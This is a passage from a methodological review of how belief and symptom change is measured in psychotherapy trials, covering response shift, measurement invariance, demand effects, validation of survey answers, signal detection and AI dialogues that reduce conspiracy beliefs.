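| THRIVE, four weeks | Relaxation | 79.0 | 56.6 | 22.4 |

The cognitive treatments lowered conviction by 26 to 38 points, and the comparison treatments lowered it by 11 to 27. Dropping precautions may have looked so effective in the one-day experiment partly because exposure with precautions in place does little to weaken a delusion.

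Simple belief testing doesn't easily explain why conviction fell in THRIVE's relaxation group, because the virtual beach had no strangers on it. On the shared-mechanism reading, these patients may have gone out calmer afterwards, dropped some of their defences, and found that nothing bad happened. On the symptom reading, their conviction fell because their anxiety did. In both groups, patients who found their treatment more credible at the outset also tended to finish with lower conviction (r = −0.28), so hope, or a wish to give the right answer, may have contributed a little. THRIVE had no untreated group, so some of the fall in both groups could also be due to the passage of four weeks.

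## Tests of whether a questionnaire keeps its meaning after treatment

Those trials all compare scores before and after treatment, so a response shift could distort their results. Therapy may be especially likely to cause one because it works on how patients judge their symptoms, and they rely on the same judgment when they fill in the questionnaire. CBT for chronic fatigue, for example, teaches patients that it is normal to be tired after a late night and that the tiredness will pass. A woman who has learned this may give her fatigue a lower number although she is as tired as before. Müller, Verdam and colleagues (2022) examine this possibility in *Response Shift After Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Targeting Severe Fatigue*. If she were anaemic, iron tablets might relieve her tiredness without affecting how she judges it.

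### What can change in an item

Researchers usually distinguish three kinds of response shift. One is *recalibration*, a change in the standard a respondent uses to choose among the answer options. *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions* (Verdam, van Ballegooijen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who answers "occasionally" to a question about sadness before and after treatment, but means a different level of depression the second time.

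*Reprioritisation* is a change in how much one aspect of a problem matters. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* (Carlier, van Eeden and colleagues, 2019) describes patients on sick leave who attach little importance to poor concentration until they return to work and realise that their job depends on being able to concentrate. *Reconceptualisation* is a change in what the concept covers, as when a patient starts to count bad sleep as part of depression.

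To test for these shifts, researchers use a model of how an answer comes about. It treats each item as an imperfect reading of a state that nobody can observe directly, such as fatigue or depression:

item score = intercept + loading × latent state + error

The latent state is the person's position on whatever the items have in common. The loading is how many points the item's score rises when the latent state rises by one unit. The intercept is the average item score of people whose latent state is zero. The error covers everything else that affects the answer. Each item has its own loading and intercept at each time. If these stay the same over time, the scale has measurement invariance over time, and only a change in the latent state can change the average score.

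Recalibration changes an item's intercept, because people in the same state now give a higher or lower answer. If patients recalibrate by different amounts or in different directions, the item's error variance may change instead. Reprioritisation changes the size of a loading. Reconceptualisation changes the pattern of loadings, for example when the sleep item's loading on depression goes from zero to positive.

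A changed loading can also distort an average. Suppose therapy reduces fatigue by two units from the starting average, which the researchers have set at zero. An item with a loading of 0.8 should fall by 1.6 points. If its loading has dropped to 0.5, it falls by only 1 point, and anyone looking at that item alone would underestimate the improvement.

### Oort's procedure

The Dutch methodologist Frans Oort published the most common version of the test in 2005. It has four steps:

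1. Fit the model to the scores from both occasions, leaving every intercept and loading free to differ. If the model fits badly even then, the later steps mean little.
2. Fit it again with each item's intercept and loading held equal over time. If the fit becomes clearly worse, at least one item has shifted.
3. Release these constraints one at a time to find out which item shifted and how, and whether it did so in the treated group, the control group or both.
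4. Estimate the change in the latent state with the shift included in the model, and compare this with the estimate that ignores it.

An invented example shows how a changed intercept can look like recovery. Four items measure the belief "I am incapable" on a seven-point scale, each with an intercept of 1 and a loading of 0.8. The patients' average belief strength is 5 both before and after therapy. Before therapy, each item averages 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5, or "agree slightly", and the total is 20. Therapy makes patients more reluctant to agree with one item, perhaps because it contains the word "always". That item's intercept falls from 1 to −1, so its average falls to −1 + 0.8 × 5 = 3, or "disagree slightly". The total drops to 18 although the belief has not changed.

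The other three items reveal the shift. If a weaker belief had lowered the total by 2 points, each of the four items should have fallen by half a point. Instead, one item fell by 2 points and the other three did not change. When the model includes a separate intercept for that item after treatment, the estimated change in the belief is zero.

If therapy lowers all four intercepts by 2 and leaves the belief at 5, every item averages 3 and the total is 12. The averages would be the same if the intercepts had stayed at 1 and the belief had weakened from 5 to 2.5, since 1 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 3. Oort's procedure detects shifts by comparing items with stable ones. Here there are no stable items and all four averages fall equally, so the procedure finds no shift and counts the whole drop as a change in belief. The same happens with unequal loadings whenever the intercepts fall in proportion to the loadings.

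Passing the test therefore doesn't rule out a change in how patients answer all the items. A patient who deliberately slants every answer would pass, and so would one who has become more reluctant to agree with any strongly worded statement. Müller and colleagues add that the method can detect a shift only if it affects most of the patients and a minority of the items. If half the patients recalibrate upwards and half downwards, the average intercept may not change.

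### What the test finds in therapy trials

Müller and colleagues applied the procedure to three Dutch trials that compared CBT for severe fatigue with a waiting list. The patients had chronic fatigue syndrome (222 people), breast cancer (123) or type 1 diabetes (107). Each answered eight items, such as "I feel tired", before treatment and five or six months later.

In each trial one item shifted, and the shift was statistically significant only in the CBT group. Among the patients with chronic fatigue syndrome, "Physically, I feel exhausted" had a lower loading after CBT, perhaps because they had come to regard physical exhaustion as a normal result of a busy day. In the other two trials, "I tire easily" had a higher loading. The effect on each item was large (0.85 to 0.93 standard deviations), but the estimated improvement in fatigue hardly changed.

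Verdam and colleagues reanalysed data from four more trials, combining two of them because both tested the same online CBT for insomnia. In the insomnia data, only the treated group showed the shift, but in the other two datasets the controls showed it too.

| Patients and measure | What shifted | Group | Improvement, ignoring the shift | Improvement, allowing for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic fatigue syndrome, fatigue | "Physically, I feel exhausted" | CBT | 1.12 | 1.12 |
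| Breast cancer, fatigue | "I tire easily" | CBT | 1.81 | 1.77 |
| Diabetes, fatigue | "I tire easily" | CBT | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| Insomnia, sleep problems | "Difficulty staying asleep" | CBT | 1.92 | 1.75 |
| Cancer survivors, personal meaning | Relation with God or a higher order | Both, in opposite directions | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Diabetes, depression | Depressed feelings | Both | 1.51 | 1.58 |

The last two columns give the improvement within the treated group, in standard deviations. They are not differences from the control group.

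The insomnia result is a real case of a changed intercept. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average for "difficulty staying asleep" fell from 3.17 to 1.38 in the CBT group, more than the improvement on the other items would predict. Verdam and colleagues suggest that patients had learned to see waking at the end of a sleep cycle as normal. Allowing for the shift reduces the estimated improvement by about 9%, the largest correction in the table, but the effect is still very large.

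But the course may have worked better on this symptom than on the others. It included sleep restriction, which means spending less time in bed in order to sleep for more of it, and this could well reduce waking at night. The model gives the same result either way, since any item that improves more than the rest gets a lower intercept. Müller and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity in the fatigue trials. Overnight sleep recordings might help settle the question for insomnia.

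The meaning of a questionnaire can also change without therapy. Among people with diabetes and depressive symptoms, depressed feelings became less important to the measurement of depression in both the CBT group and the waiting-list group. Verdam and colleagues think this is at least partly the natural course of depression. Without a control group, the change would have looked like an effect of CBT.

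The finding that only CBT patients shifted in the fatigue trials is uncertain because Müller and colleagues tested each group separately. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not establish that the groups differ. In the chronic fatigue syndrome trial, the control group was also about half the size of the CBT group (73 patients against 149), so a similar shift in the control group would have been harder to detect.

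The overall test in step 2 was significant in that trial (p = .018) but not in the cancer trial (p = .145) or the diabetes trial (p = .055). Müller and colleagues tested single items anyway, because the overall test had only a 42% chance of detecting a moderate shift in the cancer trial and a 34% chance in the diabetes trial. They did not correct for the number of tests, so some of the shifts may be false positives.

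### Entry cut-offs and rising consistency

Internal consistency, the degree to which items vary together, rose sharply in all three fatigue trials. It rose among patients on the waiting lists as well as those who received CBT, so the rise alone does not show that CBT taught patients to think about fatigue more coherently.

Consistency was probably low at the start because the trials admitted only people who scored at least 35 on the fatigue scale, which runs from 8 to 56. Everyone was therefore severely tired, and patients differed little. Much of the remaining variation was random error, which keeps consistency low. Months later some patients had recovered and others had not, so the scores were far more spread out.

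The published figures allow a rough check. If Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of internal consistency, is the share of the total score's variance that is not error, the error variance is (1 − alpha) × SD², where SD is the score's standard deviation.

| Trial and group | Alpha before → after | SD before → after | Error variance before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic fatigue syndrome, CBT | .69 → .95 | 5.2 → 13.8 | 8.5 → 9.5 |
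| Chronic fatigue syndrome, waiting list | .69 → .90 | 5.2 → 9.9 | 8.5 → 9.8 |
| Breast cancer, CBT | .79 → .93 | 7.0 → 11.1 | 10.3 → 8.6 |
| Breast cancer, waiting list | .74 → .90 | 7.4 → 11.1 | 14.3 → 12.4 |
| Diabetes, CBT | .77 → .93 | 6.2 → 10.5 | 8.8 → 7.7 |
| Diabetes, waiting list | .71 → .90 | 5.9 → 10.4 | 10.2 → 10.8 |

The error variance barely changed in any of the six groups. Nearly all of the rise in consistency comes from the greater spread between patients, which can happen without any change in what the items mean.

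Entry cut-offs can also interfere with the invariance test. When researchers admit people by their total score on the same questionnaire, someone who scores low on one item gets in only if other items make up for it. This weakens the correlations between items at the start. After treatment, nobody has to reach the cut-off, so the correlations recover and the loadings may appear to have changed. A control group admitted under the same rule helps to expose the problem, but only partly, because patients who improve more also move further from the cut-off.

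### Depression scales

Some of the best evidence that response shifts can matter comes from a large US National Institute of Mental Health trial of depression treatments, including psychotherapy and medication. In *Response shifts in mental health interventions*, Fokkema, Smits and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the patients' answers to the Beck Depression Inventory. Scores after treatment appeared to overestimate how depressed patients were, compared with scores before it. Measurement errors had also become smaller and the different aspects of depression correlated more strongly, which Fokkema and colleagues interpreted as patients getting better at assessing their own depression.

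A greater spread of scores could explain the stronger correlations, as in the fatigue trials, but it would not so easily explain why the changes were more apparent after psychotherapy than after medication. If that difference is real, a simple comparison of scores would make psychotherapy look less effective than it was. According to Verdam and colleagues, P. C. Wu found the opposite bias in 2016, with recalibration exaggerating the benefit of CBT for school students. So researchers have to test each trial separately rather than apply a standard correction.

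Carlier and colleagues tested for shifts in a questionnaire's meaning among 206 Dutch psychiatric outpatients, most of whom had depression or an anxiety disorder. They found that items on suicide and hopelessness became more distinct from the other mood items, and that one item on physical complaints and one on cognitive complaints gained importance. Adjusting for these shifts barely changed the estimated improvements. However, their model already fitted poorly before treatment, so it is weak evidence of what changed. The study also had no control group.

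The PHQ-9, which has nine items on depression, and the GAD-7, which has seven on anxiety, are short questionnaires that are especially common in clinics. In *Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the PHQ-9 and GAD-7*, Ong, Pierce and colleagues (2022) analysed the answers of 4,323 patients in a partial hospital programme, which provides intensive day treatment. In a sample this size, even a trivial shift can make a scale fail a strict test, but they also used approximate methods that tolerate small differences. They could not establish invariance for either scale, and they warn against relying on raw differences between scores before and after treatment. Items about the body were more stable than items about feelings and thoughts, which is a concern for measuring beliefs.

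*Measurement stability and differential domain-specific trajectories of the PHQ-9 in late-life depression* (Ndukwe, Scazufca and Van de Ven, 2026) compared the answers that 558 Brazilians aged 60 or over gave to a nine-item depression questionnaire at the start of a trial and three and eight months later. The loadings, which measure how strongly each item is related to depression, held steady. The level of depression at which people chose a higher answer seemed to change, but only for sleep, fatigue and suicidal thoughts. Three-quarters of the participants had high blood pressure and over 40% had diabetes, so tiredness and bad sleep could easily change for reasons unrelated to depression. The evidence of a shift is also marginal, because holding all nine items constant over time worsened the model's fit by slightly less than the conventional limit.

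The entry rules may have contributed to the shifts here too. Everyone had scored at least 10 out of 27 on the PHQ-9, and the trial had excluded people at acute risk of suicide. Few participants can have scored high on the item about suicidal thoughts at the start, which makes that item's starting values unreliable. Ndukwe and colleagues did not test whether the questionnaire worked the same way in the treated and untreated groups, so their results cannot show whether treatment caused any of the shifts.

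In *Measuring depression over time . . . Or not?*, Fried, van Borkulo and colleagues (2016) concluded more broadly that none of the four common depression scales they examined measured a single underlying state or was invariant over time. Clinicians rather than patients fill in some of these scales, so a failed test need not mean that patients understand the questions differently.

How much this matters depends partly on how one interprets a total score. Fried describes two interpretations on his website, in *depression scales are not unidimensional or measurement invariant*. A total can indicate an underlying disorder, as spots indicate measles, or it can simply count a person's problems. A count can be useful even if the problems have no common cause. But researchers who claim that a treatment weakened a belief need the first kind of score, because their claim is about whatever underlies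 the answers.

Researchers also disagree about how much invariance is enough. Carlier and colleagues describe one view that requires only a single stable item for each latent state, and a stricter one that requires most items to be stable. The fatigue trials meet both standards, with seven of eight items unchanged. Others argue that a new perspective is part of what treatment should achieve, and that correcting for it would remove some of the benefit.

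### Belief scales

Nearly all of these tests concern symptoms, and tests of belief scales seem to be rare. Müller and colleagues cite one by Chen and Yang (2020), a simulation based on real data about CBT for insomnia and dysfunctional beliefs about sleep. They list it among the studies indicating that an unnoticed shift can bias a result in either direction. Wu's finding in school students is also relevant because much of the recalibration was in items about negative attitudes.

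Müller and colleagues measured beliefs about fatigue only to see whether they could explain the shifts. Scores for catastrophic thinking about fatigue fell from 23.3 to 18.0 after CBT for chronic fatigue syndrome, and from 23.6 to 21.0 on the waiting list. The researchers analysed these scores as if they contained no error and meant the same thing on both occasions. But CBT addresses catastrophic thinking directly, so response shift is at least as plausible in these scores as in the fatigue items.

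Researchers who applied Oort's procedure to a scale like the DAS could also mistake a change in the target belief for recalibration. Suppose therapy concentrates on "If I fail at work, I am a failure as a person". Agreement with this statement falls by 3 points, while agreement with the other statements falls by 1. Researchers using Oort's procedure would attribute the extra 2 points to a lower intercept and label them recalibration. Researchers using a specificity contrast would count the same 2 points as evidence that therapy had changed the target belief. The scores alone are not enough to tell which interpretation is correct.

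One solution is to write several differently worded items for each target belief and model each belief as a separate latent state. Scores on all of a belief's items should fall together if the belief weakens, whereas an item that patients have merely come to read differently should change separately from the rest. This method would still miss a change in meaning shared by all the items about failure, so it would be worth asking some patients what they now understand "failure" to mean.

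These tests can't be used on the conviction ratings in the delusion trials, because a single rating has no other items to compare it with. Researchers can instead ask patients after treatment to re-rate how strongly they held the belief before it, which is known as a retrospective pretest. But people misremember how strongly they believed something, and someone who feels better may exaggerate how bad things were. A randomised study by Nolte and colleagues (2012), which Verdam and colleagues cite, also found that including retrospective questions changed the answers people gave about their current state.

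## Experiments that change the conditions of answering

An experiment can detect a patient who slants every answer on a questionnaire the same way, which statistical tests of the questionnaire cannot. The investigator gives everyone the same intervention, then varies the conditions under which they answer: who asks, who will see the answer, whether money depends on it, or whether respondents can tell what the study is for. If the investigator assigns these conditions at random, the groups should hold the same beliefs on average, so a difference between their answers comes from the conditions.

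This makes it a test for changed reporting only, since people take a lifted mood or a well-rehearsed reply with them to any audience.

### When misreporting biases a trial

A trial can still show whether an intervention worked when many people misreport, as long as misreporting is about the same in every group. Suppose a programme discourages stealing, and a survey afterwards asks people whether they stole anything in the past two weeks. The numbers in this example are invented.

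| What happens | Control group, true → reported | Treated group, true → reported | True effect (points) | Estimated effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 30% → 30% | 20% → 20% | −10 | −10 |
| A quarter of thieves in each group deny it | 30% → 22.5% | 20% → 15% | −10 | −7.5 |
| The programme fails, and 10% of control thieves but 40% of treated thieves deny it | 30% → 27% | 30% → 18% | 0 | −9 |

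If thieves in both groups lie at the same rate, the survey understates the programme's effect but does not create a false one. But if the programme makes thieves more likely to lie, a programme that doesn't reduce theft will appear to work. A fixed bias does even less harm than an equal rate of lying, because if everyone rates their conviction five points too low, the difference between the group averages stays the same.

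Blattman, Jamison and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the measurement error*, express this in one line:

estimated effect = δ · θ + γ

Here θ is the true effect, δ is the fraction of a true difference that appears in people's answers, and γ is the change in reporting that the treatment causes by itself. The bias is therefore (δ − 1) · θ + γ. In the second row of the table, δ is 0.75 and γ is zero. In the last row, θ is zero and γ is −9, so the whole estimate is bias.

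Therapy seems almost designed to produce a γ, since patients learn which answer counts as healthy.

### Checking survey answers in Monrovia

This worry was especially serious for Blattman and colleagues. They had recruited 999 poor young men in the Liberian capital. At the start, 53% said they had stolen something in the past two weeks and 44% said they used marijuana daily. The researchers randomly offered half of the men eight weeks of group CBT, with three four-hour meetings a week. The facilitators, some of them former fighters or reformed street youths, encouraged the men to plan ahead, control their anger and give up crime and drugs. A second lottery then gave some of the men 200 dollars, so there were four groups, assigned to therapy, cash, both or neither.

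In the surveys, men who had received both treatments reported much less crime than the control group, even a year later. But they had spent two months in a programme where they were told that crime was wrong, and the evidence was their own answers in a 90-minute interview with about 300 questions.

To check the men's survey answers, the researchers randomly selected 297 of roughly 4,100 follow-up surveys and sent local staff, called validators, to spend time with the men who had answered them. The validators reached 240. They aimed to visit each man four times within ten days of his survey, for about three hours each time, and wore ordinary clothes rather than the survey team's green T-shirts. They ate with him, helped with his work, and told true stories about friends who had stolen or about their own periods of homelessness. Then they steered the conversation to what he had done in the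 two weeks before the survey. They took notes out of sight, sometimes pretending to send a text message. Nobody told them his survey answers or his treatment group, though he might mention the treatment himself.

The validators determined the answers to six yes-or-no questions about each man. Four were about behaviour he might want to hide: stealing, gambling, marijuana use and homelessness. The other two were about ordinary spending, on charging a phone and visiting a video club.

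Men's survey answers matched the validators' records about 80% of the time on the sensitive behaviours. Stealing was slightly more common in the survey (22%) than in the validators' records (20%). Only gambling was clearly underreported, at 18% in the survey against 29% in the records. The next table gives the average number of behaviours men reported in the survey minus the average number the validators recorded, so a negative figure means that men underreported.

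| Group | Sensitive behaviours (out of 4) | Spending (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.07 | −0.50 |
| Therapy only | −0.04 | −0.17 |
| Cash only | −0.29 | −0.23 |
| Therapy and cash | +0.02 | −0.19 |

If anything, the men who received both therapy and cash hid the least, although the researchers had feared that men who had been through therapy would hide the most. According to the survey, the combination reduced the sensitive behaviours by 0.40 out of four compared with the control group. Correcting for the difference in misreporting increases that reduction to 0.52, or to 0.45 if the analysis also adjusts for the men's characteristics at the start.

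The published article concludes that underreporting of most sensitive behaviours was low and uncorrelated with treatment. The abstract of an earlier version, *Measuring the measurement error* (2014), reported no evidence of underreporting of sensitive behaviours. By July 2015, Blattman and colleagues were writing that the control and cash-only groups had underreported these behaviours relative to the other groups, and the highlights attached to the accepted manuscript of the final article still include that claim. The estimates point in that direction but are too imprecise to support it.

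The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out that underreporting explains much of the apparent reduction. With 240 men spread over four groups, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in misreporting of 0.36, which is nearly as large as the effect it was checking. The standard error implies a 95% interval for the extra misreporting in the combined group of roughly −0.24 to +0.47. At −0.24, underreporting would explain about 60% of the apparent reduction.

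For therapy without cash, the result depends on whether the analysis adjusts for the men's characteristics at the start. The survey effect is about −0.19 either way. Correcting for misreporting leaves it at −0.19 without the adjustment, but moves it to +0.02 (standard error 0.26) with the adjustment. The exercise therefore supports the study's main finding, on therapy with cash, better than it supports the effect of therapy alone.

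Misreporting did differ between groups on spending. Blattman and colleagues had not expected this, and despite years of work with this population they had wrongly predicted which answers to distrust. Of the two spending items, men in the control group left out half an item on average, and men in each treated group left out less than half as much. In the uncorrected survey answers, cash appeared to raise this spending slightly, but the estimated effect becomes negative after correcting for misreporting. Blattman and colleagues suggest that men who had received nothing may have wanted to look poor enough to qualify for a future programme, or that treated men took more care to remember.

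All of this assumes that the validators got closer to the truth than the survey did. They witnessed marijuana use or found direct evidence of it in 31% of cases, but did so for stealing in only 3%. The check on stealing therefore mostly compared what a man told a stranger with a questionnaire with what he told a friendly validator a few days later. He may have repeated his survey answer to stay consistent, or wanted to seem reformed to both. A check on the belief "I am incapable" would have this weakness in every case, because a belief can't be observed directly.

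Validation is affordable. Each validation cost about $80, compared with $70 for a survey, and the whole exercise took less than 3% of the research budget. A therapy trial could similarly send someone with no visible connection to the clinic to talk to a random tenth of its patients.

### Inducing demand on purpose

Another approach is to deliberately strengthen the demand effect and measure how far the answers move. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, did this with about 19,000 online participants and eleven standard economics tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or working for pay. In the weak version, the researchers told some people that they expected participants to give, work or invest more than normal, and told others that they expected less. In the strong version, they asked people to do more, or less, than normal as a favor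 ("You will do us a favor if you...").

The weak prompts moved behaviour by 0.13 standard deviations on average, and in most tasks the shift was not statistically significant. The strong prompts moved it by 0.6, and by more than a full standard deviation in the most sensitive task. So participants can change their behaviour to please a researcher when they know exactly what he wants, but telling them only what he expects has little effect.

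The prompts also give a range for the true effect. Suppose that patients rate their conviction in a belief from 0 to 100 after either having therapy or waiting for it. Just before rating, half of each group read that the researchers expect low ratings, and the other half read that the researchers expect high ones. The averages in this example are invented.

| Group | Told that researchers expect low ratings | Told that researchers expect high ratings |
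|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 46 | 52 |
| Waiting list | 62 | 66 |

If the demand already present in the trial is weaker than these prompts, the therapy group's undistorted average lies between 46 and 52, and the waiting list's between 62 and 66. Therapy then lowers the average by at least 10 points (from 62 to 52) and at most 20 (from 66 to 46). When de Quidt and colleagues applied this method to the effect of performance pay on effort, the range excluded zero even with the strong prompts.

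The conclusion depends on that condition. One sentence on a screen is probably a stronger hint than an online participant would otherwise get, but it may be much weaker than six months with a therapist who plainly hopes the patient will improve.

A demand effect of 0.13 standard deviations, the size the weak prompts produced, can still matter when the treatment effect is not large. In the Feeling Safe trial, the cognitive programme outdid befriending by 10.7 points. If patients in the cognitive programme felt more demand than those in befriending, and the extra demand was as strong as the weak prompts, it would account for about 4 of those points. Extra demand as strong as the request for a favour would more than account for the whole difference. These estimates are rough because they apply figures from economic games to delusions. The same psychologists also gave both treatments, so much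 of the patients' wish to please them should cancel out.

In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) tested opinions and stated choices, which are closer to beliefs. They repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants in total, and randomly chose which participants to tell about the hypothesis. In one experiment, people picked which of two news items they would read. Some were told beforehand that the researchers expected them to favour outlets friendly to their party, and others that the researchers expected them to favour critical ones.

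Mummolo and Peterson subtracted each experiment's effect among people who did not know the hypothesis from its effect among people who did. If participants try to help confirm the hypothesis, the effect should be larger among those who know it, but it was not. In one version of the news experiment, knowing the hypothesis made people slightly less likely to confirm it, though this did not recur when Mummolo and Peterson ran it again. They then offered some participants an extra 25 cents for answering as the hypothesis predicted. Demand effects appeared in some of these experiments, but there was still no effect on average across all of them.

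Participants may not have been reading, which would also explain such a clean result. The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) attributes this objection to Sood, who had studied the quality of answers from online workers. Mummolo and Peterson's own figures give it some support. When asked later to pick the hypothesis from a list, 33% of people who had received no information chose correctly. In the first news experiment, stating the hypothesis raised that share by only 19 percentage points. If each of those extra people had shifted an answer by 10 points to please the researchers, the average would have moved by about 2 points, which is easy to miss.

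Inattention also limits demand effects in ordinary online surveys, so Mummolo and Peterson's reassurance holds for the studies they had in mind but not for patients, who have good reason to pay attention.

In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence since then and conclude that the potential impact of these effects is limited and that good design normally controls them. In experimental economics, good design often means concealing the hypothesis and showing each participant only one condition. Therapists cannot conceal which belief they are treating, because the patient has to help treat it. The deliberate prompts are therefore more useful for therapy trials. They add one sentence to the final questionnaire, although a trial would need many more patients to estimate both ends of the range well.

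### Paying for accurate answers

If people give an answer because it is pleasant or loyal, paying them may lead them to give the one they believe. American supporters of the two main parties often disagree about facts, such as whether unemployment rose under a given president. According to Mummolo and Peterson, Bullock and colleagues found in 2015 that bonuses of about 25 cents halved these gaps. Such small payments probably did not change what people thought about the economy, so much of the gap probably came from people giving answers that favored their party over ones they believed.

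The objection is that a bonus rewards whatever answer the researcher will mark as correct. A man who distrusts official statistics may write down the official figure because he knows the researcher will check answers against it. His answer then moves towards the researcher's belief without revealing his own, because the payment has replaced one pressure to give a particular answer with another.

Mummolo and Peterson's result bears on this, because they openly offered participants 25 cents for the expected response and got no consistent change. But their task was harder than earning a bonus for a correct fact, which only requires guessing which answer the researcher thinks is true. Their participants had to remember a hypothesis about news outlets and work out which choice would support it. Failure at that task is weak evidence that nobody manages the easier one.

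A partisan answer can also be sincere. Roush and Sood (2026), in *An Unclear Gap*, showed people small declines in unemployment and inflation and asked whether things had got better, stayed about the same or got worse. Some versions of the question mentioned President Obama, a Democrat, and others mentioned the Republican Congress. People rated the same figures 5 to 10 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the question mentioned the party they opposed. Ignorance of the figures cannot explain the difference, because people were shown them. They may have been cheering for their own party, or they may honestly have required a larger decline from the other party before calling it an improvement. A bonus for the correct figure would not distinguish these explanations, because "got better" has no agreed cut-off.

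Investigators also can't pay for correct answers about most beliefs in therapy, because statements such as "I am a failure as a person" have no answer key. They could instead pay a patient for accurate predictions that follow from the belief, such as how many of ten colleagues will respond kindly when he admits a mistake. This tests something he believes about the world, but it may miss what he thinks of himself.

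### Hiding the purpose, and asking someone else

A cheaper way to keep participants from answering to please the researchers is to ask again later in what looks like a different study. Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart call this an obfuscated follow-up in *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (2023). Some weeks after the intervention, participants are invited to a survey with a new title and layout, where the question about the targeted belief sits among unrelated ones. Someone who had only been agreeing with the researchers has no reason to keep doing so when the survey seems to come from someone else.

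If the change persists in a disguised survey, a demand effect becomes much less likely. If the change has gone, the result is ambiguous, because real changes of belief also fade. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by randomly assigning half the participants to an openly linked survey and half to a disguised one, both on the same day. Patients may see through the disguise if they recognise a sentence they spent weeks discussing. They must also have agreed in advance to further contact, as the men in Monrovia had.

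Many therapy trials instead use ratings by a clinician who does not know which treatment the patient had. This keeps the clinician's hopes from biasing the rating, but it does less to prevent bias from the patient's hopes. The clinician learns about guilt or hopelessness mainly by asking, so a patient who skews his answers on a questionnaire can do the same in an interview.

Comparing self-ratings with clinicians' ratings can still help show whether patients overstate how much treatment helped. If they do, and blinded clinicians see through it, treatments should look better in self-ratings. Cuijpers and colleagues compared the two in a 2010 meta-analysis of psychotherapy for depression, *Self-reported versus clinician-rated symptoms of depression as outcome measures in psychotherapy research on depression*, and found a larger effect in clinicians' ratings. So self-reports do not seem to exaggerate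 the benefit relative to interviews. But clinicians' ratings may themselves be inflated, because patients might be more eager to please a person than a form and often let slip which treatment they had. Interviews and questionnaires also weight symptoms differently. And the finding concerns symptoms, which an experienced interviewer can partly observe in a patient's speech and movements, while a conviction rating can't be checked that way.

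### Better judgment or more distrust

When an intervention aims to improve how people sort true claims from false ones, an investigator can use a test that is hard to pass just by trying to please. *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* are short online games that teach players the tricks of misinformation by letting them use those tricks. Afterwards, players rate fake headlines as less reliable. This could mean that they have learned to spot fakes, or that they now distrust headlines in general.

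Signal detection theory separates the two by including true headlines. A hit is a fake headline that the player calls fake, and a false alarm is a true headline that the player calls fake. Discrimination, written *d′*, is the distance between the two rates after converting each to a position on the normal curve:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The criterion, *c*, is minus the average of the same two *z* values. A lower *c* means the player calls headlines fake more readily, whether they are real or fake. In this invented example, two groups of players start with the same values.

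| Players | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Afterwards, better judgment | 70% | 13% | 1.65 | 0.30 |
| Afterwards, more distrust | 70% | 28% | 1.11 | 0.03 |

Both groups now catch 70% of the fake headlines, so a study that used only fakes would report the same success for each. But the distrustful players are no better than before at telling fake headlines from true ones. They have become more inclined to call any headline fake, and they now reject more than a quarter of the true ones.

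In *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news* (2023), Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five earlier studies of the two games. Players had given ratings on a scale, so the reanalysis compared hits and false alarms at every possible cut-off rather than at one. When the true and fake items were comparable, the games did not improve discrimination but did make players more inclined to call everything false.

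The same scores help with demand effects. A player who wants to please the designers can lower his *c* by calling more headlines fake. Unless he was not trying before and now makes an effort, wanting to please them won't raise his *d′*, because that requires knowing which headlines are fake.

Therapists could use the same design by asking a patient to judge a mixture of gloomy statements about his own life, only some of which the evidence supports. If he rejects only the unsupported ones after therapy, his judgment has improved, but if he rejects them all, he has only raised his criterion for accepting them. Agreeing on which statements are true would be hard, though some could be predictions about the coming week, which can be checked.

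### Conversations about a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pennycook and Rand combined several of these safeguards in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory in their own words, gave their reasons, and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Some then had a short written conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model instructed to argue against the theory using the evidence the person had cited. The control group talked with the model about something unrelated.

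Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. Each participant chose the theory, so the experiment measured one particular belief, as the delusion trials do. The control conversation controls for the effect of chatting with a model. Belief in true conspiracies did not fall, which is evidence against the possibility that participants expressed more scepticism in general to be agreeable.

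Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell, though by less. If one distrustful outlook supports many such theories, weakening belief in one should slightly weaken belief in the others. But the same pattern would appear if participants had realized that the researchers disapproved of conspiracy theories and adjusted their answers to match, especially about the theory they had discussed. Two months is a long time for politeness to last, but participants knew they were answering the same research project and may have remembered their earlier answers. A follow-up disguised as an unrelated study would have been a stronger test for demand effects than a delayed one.

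A later experiment, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (Boissin and colleagues, 2025), led some participants to think they were talking to a human expert. Their conspiracy beliefs fell about as much as those of the other participants, so the effect does not seem to depend on people treating a machine as a neutral authority or feeling less embarrassed in front of one.

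*Just the facts* (2025), by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, bears more directly on demand effects. When the model had to persuade people without using factual evidence, the drop in their ratings largely disappeared. Participants in that condition could tell just as easily which answer the model was arguing for, so if people had lowered their ratings to please it, they should have done so there too.

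## Comparing answers with behaviour and physical measurement

Watching what the patient does might expose a well-practised answer that a change of audience can't. The investigator works out what someone who had lost the target belief would do differently, then checks whether the patient does it. For example, a man who has stopped believing that passengers on the bus intend to harm him should stay on until his stop. The prediction has to be roughly that specific, because many things besides a changed belief can make someone more active or better rested.

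### Approaching the feared object

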